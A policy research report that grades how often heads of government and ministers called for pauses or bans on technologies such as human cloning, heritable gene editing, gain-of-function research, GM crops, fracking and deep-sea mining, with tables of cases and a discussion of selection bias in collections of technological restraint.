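On 9 August 2001 George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to stem cells that laboratories had already extracted. Clinton had told the NIH in December 1994 not to pay for creating embryos for research. Both decisions left private laboratories free to carry on. Under the coding rules, such a decision scores 2 if the reason is danger and 0 if it is the budget. The rules don't cover moral objections. Danger is the closest match, since the leader believes the work itself does harm, so both presidents get a doubtful 2. Bush's is especially doubtful because his decision also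 provided the first federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research. Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009.

Bush took a much clearer position on human cloning, urging the Senate in April 2002 to ban all of it, including for research. His call scores a 3 and counts as a ban. Unlike Clinton's request, it would have stopped work that a company was already doing. Advanced Cell Technology, in Massachusetts, had announced in November 2001 that it had cloned human embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill to ban human cloning, but the Senate never did.

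The same disagreement prevented a treaty. In 2001, France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban only the cloning of babies, a practice nearly every government opposed. The world's science academies also supported a ban of that kind through IAP, their international network. Bush told the UN General Assembly in September 2004 that he supported a Costa Rican proposal to ban cloning for research too. Neither side would give way, and in March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, calling on members to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Ambassadors cast those votes, so this report does not grade any leader on them.

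Governments almost unanimously opposed cloning babies, but they failed to write a treaty against it because some insisted on a wider halt.

### Edited babies

Gene editing lets scientists change DNA at a chosen place. If they edit an embryo, the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals against using the technique to make babies, and Berg signed one of them. A month later a Chinese team reported editing human embryos, though it had chosen embryos that could not develop into babies.

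The White House responded on 26 May 2015 with the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *A Note on Genome Editing*, in which the Obama administration called altering inherited DNA for clinical purposes "a line that should not be crossed at this time". Saey, in *White House hits pause on editing human germline cells*, identified the author as John Holdren, the office's director, and described the note as support for a moratorium. That reading is fair because "should not" is a call to refrain and "at this time" makes it temporary, so Holdren gets a 3.

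Obama's case is harder to classify. Holdren wrote in the name of the administration, presumably not against the president's wishes. But the rules require a leader to sign, announce or publicly defend a decision, so the statement goes only in the broad count. In December 2015 Obama signed a spending bill in which Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. His signature is weak evidence of his own views, as George H. W. Bush's was on nuclear testing.

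In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Within days China's health and science authorities condemned the work and ordered those involved to stop. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003, so the order was closer to enforcing a rule than to calling for a pause. This report scores the order as a 4 from ministries, limited to one team, for the same reason that it counts Naoto Kan's request about one power plant. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

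In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, asked governments to commit to a moratorium on making edited babies and suggested that it last five years. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, backed them. In May 2025, three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year international moratorium.

The usual accounts of these events don't quote a sitting head of government joining any of the calls. This is weak evidence that none did, because a sentence in a speech to a national ethics council could easily go unnoticed abroad. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that genetically designed people might be worse than a nuclear bomb, but this was a warning, which scores a 1. Many leaders also had little reason to ask for a pause at home. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The White House and National Academies approaches to altering the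 human germline* noted in 2015 that dozens of countries already prohibited the practice by law.

### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve and prepare vaccines. In 2011 Dutch and American teams made strains of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year.

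In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That July, a group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks. In October, the White House science office and the health department stopped new funding for experiments that would make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing them to pause voluntarily. The request scores a 3 in the broad count because it came from officials rather than Obama. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, during Trump's first term, and replaced it with case-by-case review.

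In his second term, Trump imposed a much wider halt. His order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until they had written a new policy. The Biden administration's policy would have taken effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

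Trump gave his officials 120 days, which would have ended the suspension in early September 2025, but they took until July 2026. About 40 projects stopped in the meantime, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the suspension with a prohibition. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described it as the first explicit prohibition. Federal agencies may not fund work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. An independent board must review work that might come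 close to meeting these criteria.

The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The pause was supposed to last four months, but it will therefore have lasted well over a year before a ban replaces it. A ban also replaced Angela Merkel's three-month moratorium on nuclear power.

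Even supporters of tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

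Trump's order gets a 4, on the assumption that federal agencies pay for nearly all American research of this kind. A coder who thinks private money matters more would give it a 2. The administration has conceded that it needs a new law to stop the research everywhere, which is the gap that Kennedy and Javits complained about in 1976. There was no accident in 2025 to explain the timing. Trump cited COVID-19 in the order, and many of his supporters blame the pandemic on a laboratory.

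The 2026 policy also covers mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which nobody has yet made. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and urged researchers not to create them unless strong evidence showed they were safe. Nineteen months later, American officials added "creation of mirror organisms" to the policy's prohibited work in a footnote. The policy encourages a worldwide end to all the research it prohibits, whoever funds it, so the statement scores a 3. The statement belongs in the broad count because Trump's 2025 order did not mention mirror life. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against mirror life.

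### How often leaders joined the scientists

| Leader | Date | Grade | Trigger event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | | | | |
| Mulley, Britain | August 1975 | 3 (minister) | Scientists' letter of 1974 | Research continued under safeguards |
| Ford, United States | September 1976 | 4 (doubtful; some experiments) | NIH guidelines | NIH later relaxed the rules |
| **Cloning and embryos** | | | | |
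| Clinton, United States | December 1994 | 2 (doubtful; funding) | NIH panel's report | Congress extended it |
| Clinton, United States | March 1997 | 3 | Dolly | No federal law |
| Chirac, France | April 1997 | 3 (ban) | Dolly | Denver text in June |
| Eight G8 leaders | June 1997 | 3 (ban; one joint text) | Dolly | Laws in seven of the eight countries |
| Council of Europe leaders | October 1997 | 3 (ban; one joint text) | Dolly | Protocol opened for signature in 1998 |
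| Bush, United States | August 2001 | 2 (doubtful; funding) | New stem-cell research | Obama lifted it in 2009 |
| Bush, United States | April 2002 | 3 (ban) | Cloned embryos | No federal law; UN declaration in 2005 |
| **Heritable gene editing** | | | | |
| Holdren, United States | May 2015 | 3 (science adviser) | Edited embryos in China | Congress blocked trials |
| Chinese ministries | November 2018 | 4 (one team) | He Jiankui's twins | Prison; criminal law in 2021 |
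| **Pathogens and mirror life** | | | | |
| White House science office and health department | October 2014 | 3 (officials) | Laboratory accidents | NIH lifted it in 2017 |
| Trump, United States | May 2025 | 4 (funding) | None recent; COVID-19 | Became a funding ban in 2026 |
| US officials, mirror life | July 2026 | 3 (officials) | Scientists' warning of 2024 | In force for federal money |

Leaving aside Ford and the Strasbourg summit, the strict count includes ten heads of government: the eight at Denver, Bush and Trump. Excluding bans reduces it to two, Clinton and Trump.

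Scientists made nine appeals for a halt in these episodes: one on recombinant DNA, two on cloning (the German association's in 1997 and the academies' in 2003), two on pathogens, three on gene editing (counting the pair of March 2015 as one) and one on mirror life. An appeal counts here as a success if, within two years, a head of government who had not already called for the halt does so. Only the German appeal meets this test, because Kohl adopted the Denver text eight weeks later, so the success rate is 1 in 9, or 11 per cent. Even this success owed little to the scientists, since Clinton had acted before their appeal and Chirac was already planning to raise cloning in Denver. Ford missed the two-year limit by eight weeks, and including him would raise the rate to 2 in 9, or 22 per cent. The 2025 appeal on gene editing could still succeed by May 2027.

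Ministers and officials responded much more often than heads of government. Adding Mulley, the 2014 funding pause, Holdren and the footnote on mirror life gives a broad figure of 5 in 9, or 56 per cent. Governments do respond to biologists' fears, but usually through a science adviser or a funding agency.

It was easier for a leader to call for a pause on cloning than on the other technologies. Voters understood cloning at once and most found it repugnant, and in 1997 no laboratory or company had to give anything up. Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research alarmed experts more, but they were technical, and many scientists depended on them. The nine cases come from well-known controversies, and appeals that everybody ignored are the hardest to find, so the true rate of endorsement is probably below 11 per cent.

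## Genetically modified crops, fracking and seabed mining

Ministers and officials make even more of the public statements when the technology concerns farming or mining. By July 2026, 46 countries supported at least a pause in seabed mining, but for most of them it is hard to find a statement of support from the president or prime minister. The grades below are based on the general historical record for crops, fracking and geoengineering, and mostly on official statements and news reports for seabed mining.

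### Europe's undeclared moratorium

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plant kills insects or survives a weedkiller. After October 1998 the European Union approved no new ones for more than five years, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999, at a meeting of environment ministers in Luxembourg, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the supply chain. Together, the five had enough votes to deny any new crop the majority it needed. The European Commission could have pushed approvals through anyway, but didn't try.

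The declaration scores a 3 and belongs in the broad count as five ministers on one occasion. Seven other countries signed a softer text, promising not to authorise any modified crop until someone had shown that it was harmless. That text is closer to a 1 because it allows any crop that passes this test.

Accounts of the episode quote ministers much more often than their prime ministers. Tony Blair spoke in favour of the technology, saying in early 1999 that he was happy to eat genetically modified food.

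The halt was so informal that governments disputed whether it existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all big exporters of modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the EU replied that it had no moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel decided that there had been one and that it had caused undue delay. The Commission had already restarted approvals in May 2004, beginning with a type of sweetcorn. A list of halts compiled from leaders' speeches would have missed this one, which affected fifteen countries.

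In October 2007, at the end of a national conference on the environment, Nicolas Sarkozy himself announced that France would suspend commercial planting of insect-resistant maize until a new expert body had assessed it. This scores a 4. French farmers had planted about 20,000 hectares of it that year, less than 1 per cent of the country's maize. French courts annulled the resulting ban more than once, but governments of both left and right reinstated it.

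### Zambia, India, Peru and Kenya

Levy Mwanawasa, the president of Zambia, made the decision with the highest stakes in this group. In August 2002, when nearly three million Zambians needed food aid, he refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. He told reporters that hunger was no justification for giving people poison. Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, so that farmers couldn't plant it. Mwanawasa refused even the milled grain, and confirmed his decision after Zambian scientists visited laboratories abroad. His government also worried that modified plants would spread and that Zambia would lose its exports to Europe. He gets a 4.

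On 9 February 2010, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium on a genetically modified aubergine. The regulator had approved it four months earlier, and Ramesh had then held public hearings in seven cities. The moratorium was to last until independent studies satisfied the public and scientists that the aubergine was safe, and it scores a 4 in the broad count. The prime minister, Manmohan Singh, never adopted the moratorium as his own position, and in 2014 he told a scientific congress that India shouldn't give in to unscientific prejudice against genetically modified crops. The moratorium has outlasted both men's time in office. Farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh have grown the same aubergine since 2014.

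President Ollanta Humala of Peru gets a 4 for signing a law in December 2011 that stopped the import and planting of genetically modified seed for ten years. The law dealt with nothing else, unlike the spending bill Barack Obama signed that included a provision on edited embryos. Humala could also have sent it back to Congress, as his predecessor, Alan García, had done with a similar bill that summer. Peru later extended the moratorium to 2035.

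Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, two months after a French team reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The public health minister, Beth Mugo, said the ban would last until there was enough evidence that the food was safe, so the coding rules count it as a pause, although it is usually called a ban. President Mwai Kibaki chaired the cabinet meeting, so he gets a 4, as Wen Jiabao did, but this score is doubtful because Mugo, not Kibaki, announced the decision. The journal retracted the rat study a year later. Kenya kept the ban until October 2022, when President William Ruto lifted it during the worst drought in forty years, but lawsuits then delayed imports.

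### Fracking in France and England

Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to crack it and release oil or gas. France had granted exploration permits with little publicity, and people in the south protested in large numbers when they found out in early 2011. In April the prime minister, François Fillon, told parliament that he wanted to cancel the permits. On 13 July President Nicolas Sarkozy signed a law that made France the first country to ban fracking, and in October he defended the policy on a visit to the affected region. Sarkozy is scored 4, and the duration is listed as a ban.

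Sarkozy's views changed after he left office. In 2014, while running for the leadership of his party, he said he couldn't accept that the United States had gained so much from shale gas while France went without. This doesn't affect the grade, but a forecaster might reasonably conclude that Sarkozy had been responding more to the protests than to the danger.

In August 2019, fracking by the company Cuadrilla caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor near Blackpool, England. The regulator reported that nobody could reliably predict how strong such tremors would be. On 2 November, less than six weeks before a general election, the business secretary, Andrea Leadsom, announced a moratorium. Prime Minister Boris Johnson then put the policy in his manifesto, promising not to support fracking unless science showed "categorically" that it was safe. Because he defended the moratorium publicly, the decision moves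 to the strict count, as a 4.

Liz Truss lifted the moratorium in September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed gas prices to record levels. Many of her own MPs objected, and a chaotic vote on fracking was among the last events of her premiership. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium on his first full day in office, saying he stood by the 2019 manifesto. This is another 4, and it followed no accident or discovery. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to make the halt permanent.

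### The Pacific leaders and the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN's law of the sea convention, decides who may explore for and mine these metals outside national waters. It has issued rules for exploration but is still negotiating the rules for mining. In 2022, a deadline for the mining rules was approaching, and companies hoped to start mining within about a year.

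On 27 June 2022, at a UN ocean conference in Lisbon, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, announced an alliance with Fiji and Samoa in favour of a moratorium (RNZ, 2022). Whipps runs Palau's government, so he gets a 3. According to Tempo's *World Leaders, Parliamentarians Call for Action to Halt Deep-Sea Mining Industry*, Fiji's prime minister, Frank Bainimarama, spoke at the event himself and also gets a 3. Samoa's ambassador to the UN spoke for Samoa, so a list of member countries is a poor guide to what their leaders said. David Panuelo, the president of Micronesia, soon joined. He told DW that seabed mining promised "significant wealth" but could cause ocean ecosystems to collapse.

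The alliance could not stop anyone from mining, and a campaigner interviewed by Mongabay (2022) described its power over the seabed authority as the "authority of persuasion". Chile, which had not joined, asked for more than most members did. Its government sent a letter to a meeting at the UN calling for 15 years without any rules that would allow mining, according to Scoop's *World Leaders Call For Urgent Action To Halt The Emerging Deep-Sea Mining*.

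### Macron's ban and Macron's moratorium

Emmanuel Macron went further at the COP27 climate summit in Egypt on 7 November 2022, when he announced that France supported a ban on all deep seabed mining. Greenpeace France's *Statement on Macron announcement against deep sea mining at COP27* quotes his announcement, which included the phrase "l'interdiction de toute exploitation" and gave no end date. France (2022) repeated the position to the seabed authority three days later and asked other countries to make the same commitment, but insisted that scientific exploration should expand. Macron gets a 3, recorded as a ban.

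By June 2025 Macron was asking for a moratorium rather than a ban. He called it an international necessity in *Discours d'ouverture de la Conférence des Nations unies sur l'Océan à Nice* (Macron, 2025), and said mining was "une folie" when so little is known about the deep sea. Angela Merkel on reactors and Donald Trump on pathogens moved in the opposite direction, from a pause to a ban. Macron probably shifted because he was now speaking for a coalition, most of whose members had never wanted a ban. France itself probably still wanted one, since in July the French Foreign Ministry's *30th session of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) Assembly and Council* (2025) used the phrase "at the very least, a precautionary pause". In November 2026 France was again pushing for a ban, together with Tuvalu, Panama and others, according to MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate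 ahead of COP31* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report.

Under the coding rules, Macron's statements count as one case. A coder who excludes bans should still include it, because Macron called for a moratorium in the 2025 speech.

### Forty-six countries

The number of countries that support a halt has grown fast. In December 2022, The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Momentum Builds to Halt the Commencement of Seabed Mining in International Waters* (2022) listed eleven that wanted a pause or moratorium, plus France. On 9 June 2025, Macron spoke of a coalition of 33 states and a campaign group's tally reached 36, according to The Japan Times (2025). The latest figure is 46, from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The authority has about 170 members, so roughly 27 per cent of them now support a halt.

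Even a total from specialist reporters can be off by one. On 28 July, after Mauritius and Mozambique had declared their support, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 28 July 2026* (2026) put the number of countries supporting a pause at 45. Two days later, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that the Republic of the Congo and Madagascar also supported one, which would make 47 unless one of them had already been counted.

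Delegates announced all four of these positions. Bissessur (2026), for example, read out the statement for Mauritius, whose prime minister was not in the room. A delegate speaks on a government's instructions, so these calls go in the broad count, but a forecaster can learn little from them about what the country's leader would be willing to say. A delegation can even go further than its leader. In July 2026, Brazil's delegates reaffirmed their support for a pause. At the Nice conference a year earlier, President Lula da Silva had criticised a "predatory race" for seabed minerals, according to DW. On its own, Lula's remark is a warning and scores a 1.

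Whipps, Bainimarama, Panuelo and Macron are therefore the only heads of government in the strict count, or 4 in 46 (9 per cent). This is a minimum, because about 60 heads of state and government went to Nice and some may have asked for a pause in speeches that the news agencies did not report. RNZ noted that Fiji, Micronesia and Papua New Guinea had taken steps against seabed mining before the alliance existed.

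### The American push to mine

The United States never joined the law of the sea convention. On 24 April 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining in American and international waters under a rarely used American law from 1980. He gets a 0, recorded as a refusal. China, which has its own mining interests, objected that the United States was bypassing the UN's rules, according to Eco-Business' *Calls for moratorium on deep-sea mining mount with China joining condemnation*. China was disputing who should issue the permits and did not ask anyone to stop mining.

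American officials have moved quickly since then. In the Pacific's main area of interest, companies have applied for or received US rights to an expanse about half the size of what the seabed authority has set aside for mining, according to Alberts's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026). The government certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, the first under Trump, and conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

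On 19 November the United States auctioned its first two seabed leases, covering about 127,500 square kilometres off American Samoa. A company bid $6 million for them (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), or about 19 cents an acre. A few days earlier, a federal court had found that a government agency failed to properly assess how mining could affect protected species, according to Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026). The leases allow surveys, but the winner needs further approval before mining.

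No company has started commercial mining of the deep seabed. This is the closest thing to a worldwide halt on an industry before it begins, but the 46 countries are only partly responsible for it. Mining in international waters is delayed mainly because the authority's members can't agree on the rules, much as European approvals were once held up by the lack of labelling rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many companies with exploration contracts were spending far less than planned and blamed the missing rules. A single American permit could end the halt, since it would not depend on the authority.

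### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In October 2010 the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention, which the United States has never joined, agreed in Nagoya that, except for small studies, no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis. The text is not binding, and delegates adopted it, so no leader gets a grade. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up had released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Baja California without asking permission. The start-up moved its launches to the United States. Mexico's announcement counts as a ban and scores a 3 in the broad count.

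### Do leaders halt only what costs them little?

An obvious explanation for these cases is that leaders call for a halt when their own economy would lose little from it. The countries with the largest industries fit this explanation. Governments of the main exporters of modified crops took legal action to end Europe's moratorium, and Obama, whose country produced more shale gas than any other, praised fracking in his speeches while France was banning it.

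Governments that halted one technology but not another provide better evidence, because the leader and the voters are the same in both cases. France and India each halted a technology that almost nobody there was earning money from. In 2011 Sarkozy banned fracking, which employed hardly anyone in France, but refused to halt nuclear power, which supplied most of the country's electricity. Ramesh blocked a genetically modified aubergine that farmers had not yet planted, but left alone the modified cotton that already covered most of India's cotton land.

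France, Germany and Britain support a pause in seabed mining even though each sponsors a company or institute with an exploration contract. Southern Fried Science, a marine biology blog, counted 13 other states that sponsor contractors, none of which seems to have joined the call. By this rough count, 3 of 16 sponsors (19 per cent) support a pause, compared with 43 of the other 156 or so members (28 per cent). Sponsors are less likely to support a pause, as expected, but the difference is small, and support from one more sponsor would nearly remove it. An exploration contract is also a weak stake because it has earned nobody any money yet.

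Some countries with more to lose have paused anyway. France has the world's second-largest maritime zone, and Panuelo thought Micronesia was giving up real wealth. Norway had opened part of its seabed to exploration, then decided to issue no licences until at least the end of 2029, according to JURIST's *UN commends Norway decision to halt issuance of deep-sea mining licences*. To pass its budget, the minority government needed the votes of small parties that opposed mining. Fiji has called for a pause on commercial mining while exploration continues in its waters, as PINA reported in *Why Fiji is urging the world to slow down on deep-sea mining* (2026).

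Mwanawasa's refusal of food during a famine is the hardest case for this explanation, because few decisions could do a country more harm. But the harm fell on hungry villagers, and Zambia had no companies selling modified maize that could lobby against him. The prospect of losses to an organised industry at home seems to deter leaders more than harm to the country as a whole.

A small stake in an industry isn't enough to produce a halt. Well over a hundred members of the seabed authority sponsor no contractor and have not asked for a pause. Poland had no shale gas industry, yet its government welcomed fracking as a way to buy less gas from Russia. Opposition may also be the reason an industry is small. England had few fracking jobs to lose in 2019 partly because protests and strict limits on tremors had delayed the companies for years.

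The drawbacks of a pause may be a better guide to when it will end than the evidence on safety. Ruto lifted Kenya's ban on genetically modified crops during a drought, and Truss lifted England's ban on fracking during a gas crisis, both within a few weeks of taking office. In each case, the drawbacks of keeping the ban had grown sharply, while the evidence on safety had hardly changed.

### How many were leaders and how many were ministers

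Heads of government made four of the ten calls on genetically modified crops, and ministers made the other six. The strict count includes all three fracking halts, although a minister announced Johnson's. Heads of government made 4 of the 46 calls on seabed mining, and a ministry announced Mexico's position on geoengineering. In total, heads of government account for 11 of 60 calls, or 18 per cent, and ministers, diplomats and officials account for the rest. Without seabed mining, the leaders' share rises to 7 of 14, or half. These figures exclude the Nagoya decision, which no country made alone, and Norway's, which concerned its own waters.

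The leaders' share of one half is probably too high, because accounts of moratoria are more likely to record a president's role than a ministry's. Bulgaria, Germany and Ireland also restricted fracking by law, and in 2015 nineteen EU countries used a new right to opt out of growing modified crops in all or part of their territory, mostly through letters from ministries. Adding these cases would almost certainly lower the leaders' share.

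Leaders tended to speak publicly when the matter had become too big for a ministry to handle, as with Zambia's famine and Johnson's election, or when they wanted to lead a campaign, as Whipps and Macron did. Otherwise they left it to the officials responsible for farming, energy or the sea. The strict count includes ten leaders, with Sarkozy counted twice.

| Leader or minister | Date | Grade | Trigger event | Outcome |
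|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modified crops** | | | | |
| Five EU environment ministers | June 1999 | 3 (ministers; one joint text) | None; public distrust | Approvals resumed in 2004 |
| Mwanawasa, Zambia | August 2002 | 4 | Food aid in a famine | Refusal held throughout the famine |
| Sarkozy, France | October 2007 | 4 (one kind of maize) | None; environment conference | Still in force |
| Ramesh, India | February 2010 | 4 (minister; one crop) | Regulator's approval | Still in force |
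| Humala, Peru | December 2011 | 4 | New rules on modified seed | Extended to 2035 |
| Kibaki, Kenya | November 2012 | 4 (doubtful) | Rat study, later retracted | Ruto lifted it in 2022 |
| **Fracking** | | | | |
| Sarkozy, France | July 2011 | 4 (ban) | Protests over permits | Still in force |
| Johnson, Britain | November 2019 | 4 (England) | Tremor near Blackpool | Truss lifted it in 2022 |
| Truss, Britain | September 2022 | 0 (lifted the halt) | Gas prices | Reversed within five weeks |
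| Sunak, Britain | October 2022 | 4 (England) | None; change of leader | Labour promised a permanent ban |
| **Seabed mining** | | | | |
| Whipps, Palau | June 2022 | 3 | Deadline for mining rules | No commercial mining yet |
| Bainimarama, Fiji | June 2022 | 3 | Deadline for mining rules | Exploration continued in Fiji |
| Panuelo, Micronesia | Mid-2022 | 3 | Deadline for mining rules | No commercial mining yet |
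| Macron, France | November 2022 | 3 (ban; moratorium in 2025) | Deadline for mining rules | No commercial mining yet |
| 42 other governments | 2022–26 | 3 (mostly delegates) | Various | No commercial mining yet |
| Trump, United States | April 2025 | 0 (refused) | None; demand for metals | First leases in November 2026 |
| Norwegian government | December 2025 | 4 (no named leader) | Budget negotiations | No licences before 2030 |
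| **Geoengineering** | | | | |
| Members of the biodiversity convention | October 2010 | 3 (delegates) | None | Not binding |
| Mexico's environment ministry | January 2023 | 3 (ministry; ban) | Start-up's balloons | Start-up left Mexico |

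## Finding the cases in which no leader called for a pause

Cloning, fracking and seabed mining appear in the tables above because of well-known attempts to stop them. People who collect moratoria don't look up technologies like the microwave oven, so a list of moratoria can't be used to calculate how often leaders call for a pause. Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome. The IAEA's list of countries with reactors solved it for 2011, but for most other technologies somebody has to find the cases in which no leader called for a pause.

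### What a list of halts can't show

Selection on the outcome also leads people to the wrong causes. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew quickly had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept workers and unions under tight control, and many of the scholars concluded that this control helped growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) graded developing countries, including slow-growing ones, from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour. Across this wider group, repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth.

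When Geddes looked at East Asia alone, the figure was 56 per cent. East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so choosing cases by region came close to choosing them by growth, even though region seems a neutral criterion. A researcher who studies only famous controversies makes a similar mistake, because a president's call for a halt helps make a controversy famous.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. In it, leaders have called for a halt to 10 of 100 technologies, and 8 of those 10 had recently had an accident. The table shows two possible histories of the other 90.

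| | Few accidents elsewhere | Many accidents elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents among the 10 technologies with a call | 8 | 8 |
| Accidents among the 90 without a call | 18 | 72 |
| Chance of a call after an accident | 8 in 26 (31%) | 8 in 80 (10%) |
| Chance of a call without an accident | 2 in 74 (3%) | 2 in 20 (10%) |

An accident makes a call more than ten times as likely in the first history and makes no difference in the second. Somebody with only a list of halts can't distinguish the two, because the list gives only the first row, which is the same in both. Many of the halts in the tables above followed an accident or a discovery, but a forecaster can't tell from that alone how often accidents lead to halts.

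### What the existing collections selected for

Several people have collected cases of technological restraint, mostly to find out whether anyone could slow down AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that seemed to advance or spread drastically more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and, less obviously, vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

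Grace was mainly arguing against the belief that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of, and a list of examples is enough to refute that. The list supports Grace's claim that deliberate slowing is "commonplace" less well, because that claim requires comparing the slowed technologies with the valuable ones that nobody slowed.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, turned the idea into the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. They deliberately selected on the outcome, which suits their question of under what circumstances such restraint can happen. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases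 they investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven plausible cases they did not, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

Heads of government hardly feature in the lessons from those three cases. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mostly credits or blames scientists, campaigners, regulators and ethics boards. A technology on the AI Impacts list can therefore still count as a 0, meaning that no head of government called for a pause.

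*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, has a broader scope, covering technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built for almost any reason. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Maas put the full list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed checking. One entry in the essay includes a denominator. States considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

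Maas worries about the opposite error, that people underestimate how often countries show restraint because they remember the weapons that were built and forget the ones that were only planned. Both errors can occur, depending on where the count starts. Starting from a list of moratoria makes halts look too common, while starting from technologies that exist today makes them look too rare, because a successfully halted technology may not be among them. This underestimate should be smaller for leaders' calls than for quiet cancellations, since a public call leaves a record even if the technology is never built.

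*Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, and of Europe's halt to genetically modified crops by 30 to 50. Even if those estimates are right, a forecaster can't apply them to a new protest movement without knowing about the movements that failed.

These collections overlap heavily with each other and with the tables above, so if fracking appears in three of them, it still counts as only one technology.

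### Starting from a list made at the time

Geddes's remedy was to define the whole set of cases to which a claim applies and, if there are too many to study, draw some at random. For technologies, the set should come from people who couldn't yet know which ones leaders would try to halt. The World Economic Forum's annual lists of emerging technologies meet this condition. *The top 10 emerging technologies for 2012* includes synthetic biology, nanoscale materials and wireless power. *These are the top 10 emerging technologies of 2016* includes blockchain, self-driving cars and miniature models of human organs. The 2026 report was the fourteenth, so the lists should contain about 140 entries in all.

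The researcher first splits any entry that bundles several technologies, then draws a random sample and publishes how the draw worked. Before searching, the researcher fixes the search terms, the languages and the period, for instance the ten years after a technology joined the list. The search for each technology covers heads of government in every country, and the researcher records searches that find nothing as carefully as successful ones. A second person, who hasn't seen the results, notes whether any prominent scientist, legislator or campaign asked for a halt. The researcher can then calculate one rate for all technologies and another for those that leaders were under some pressure to stop.

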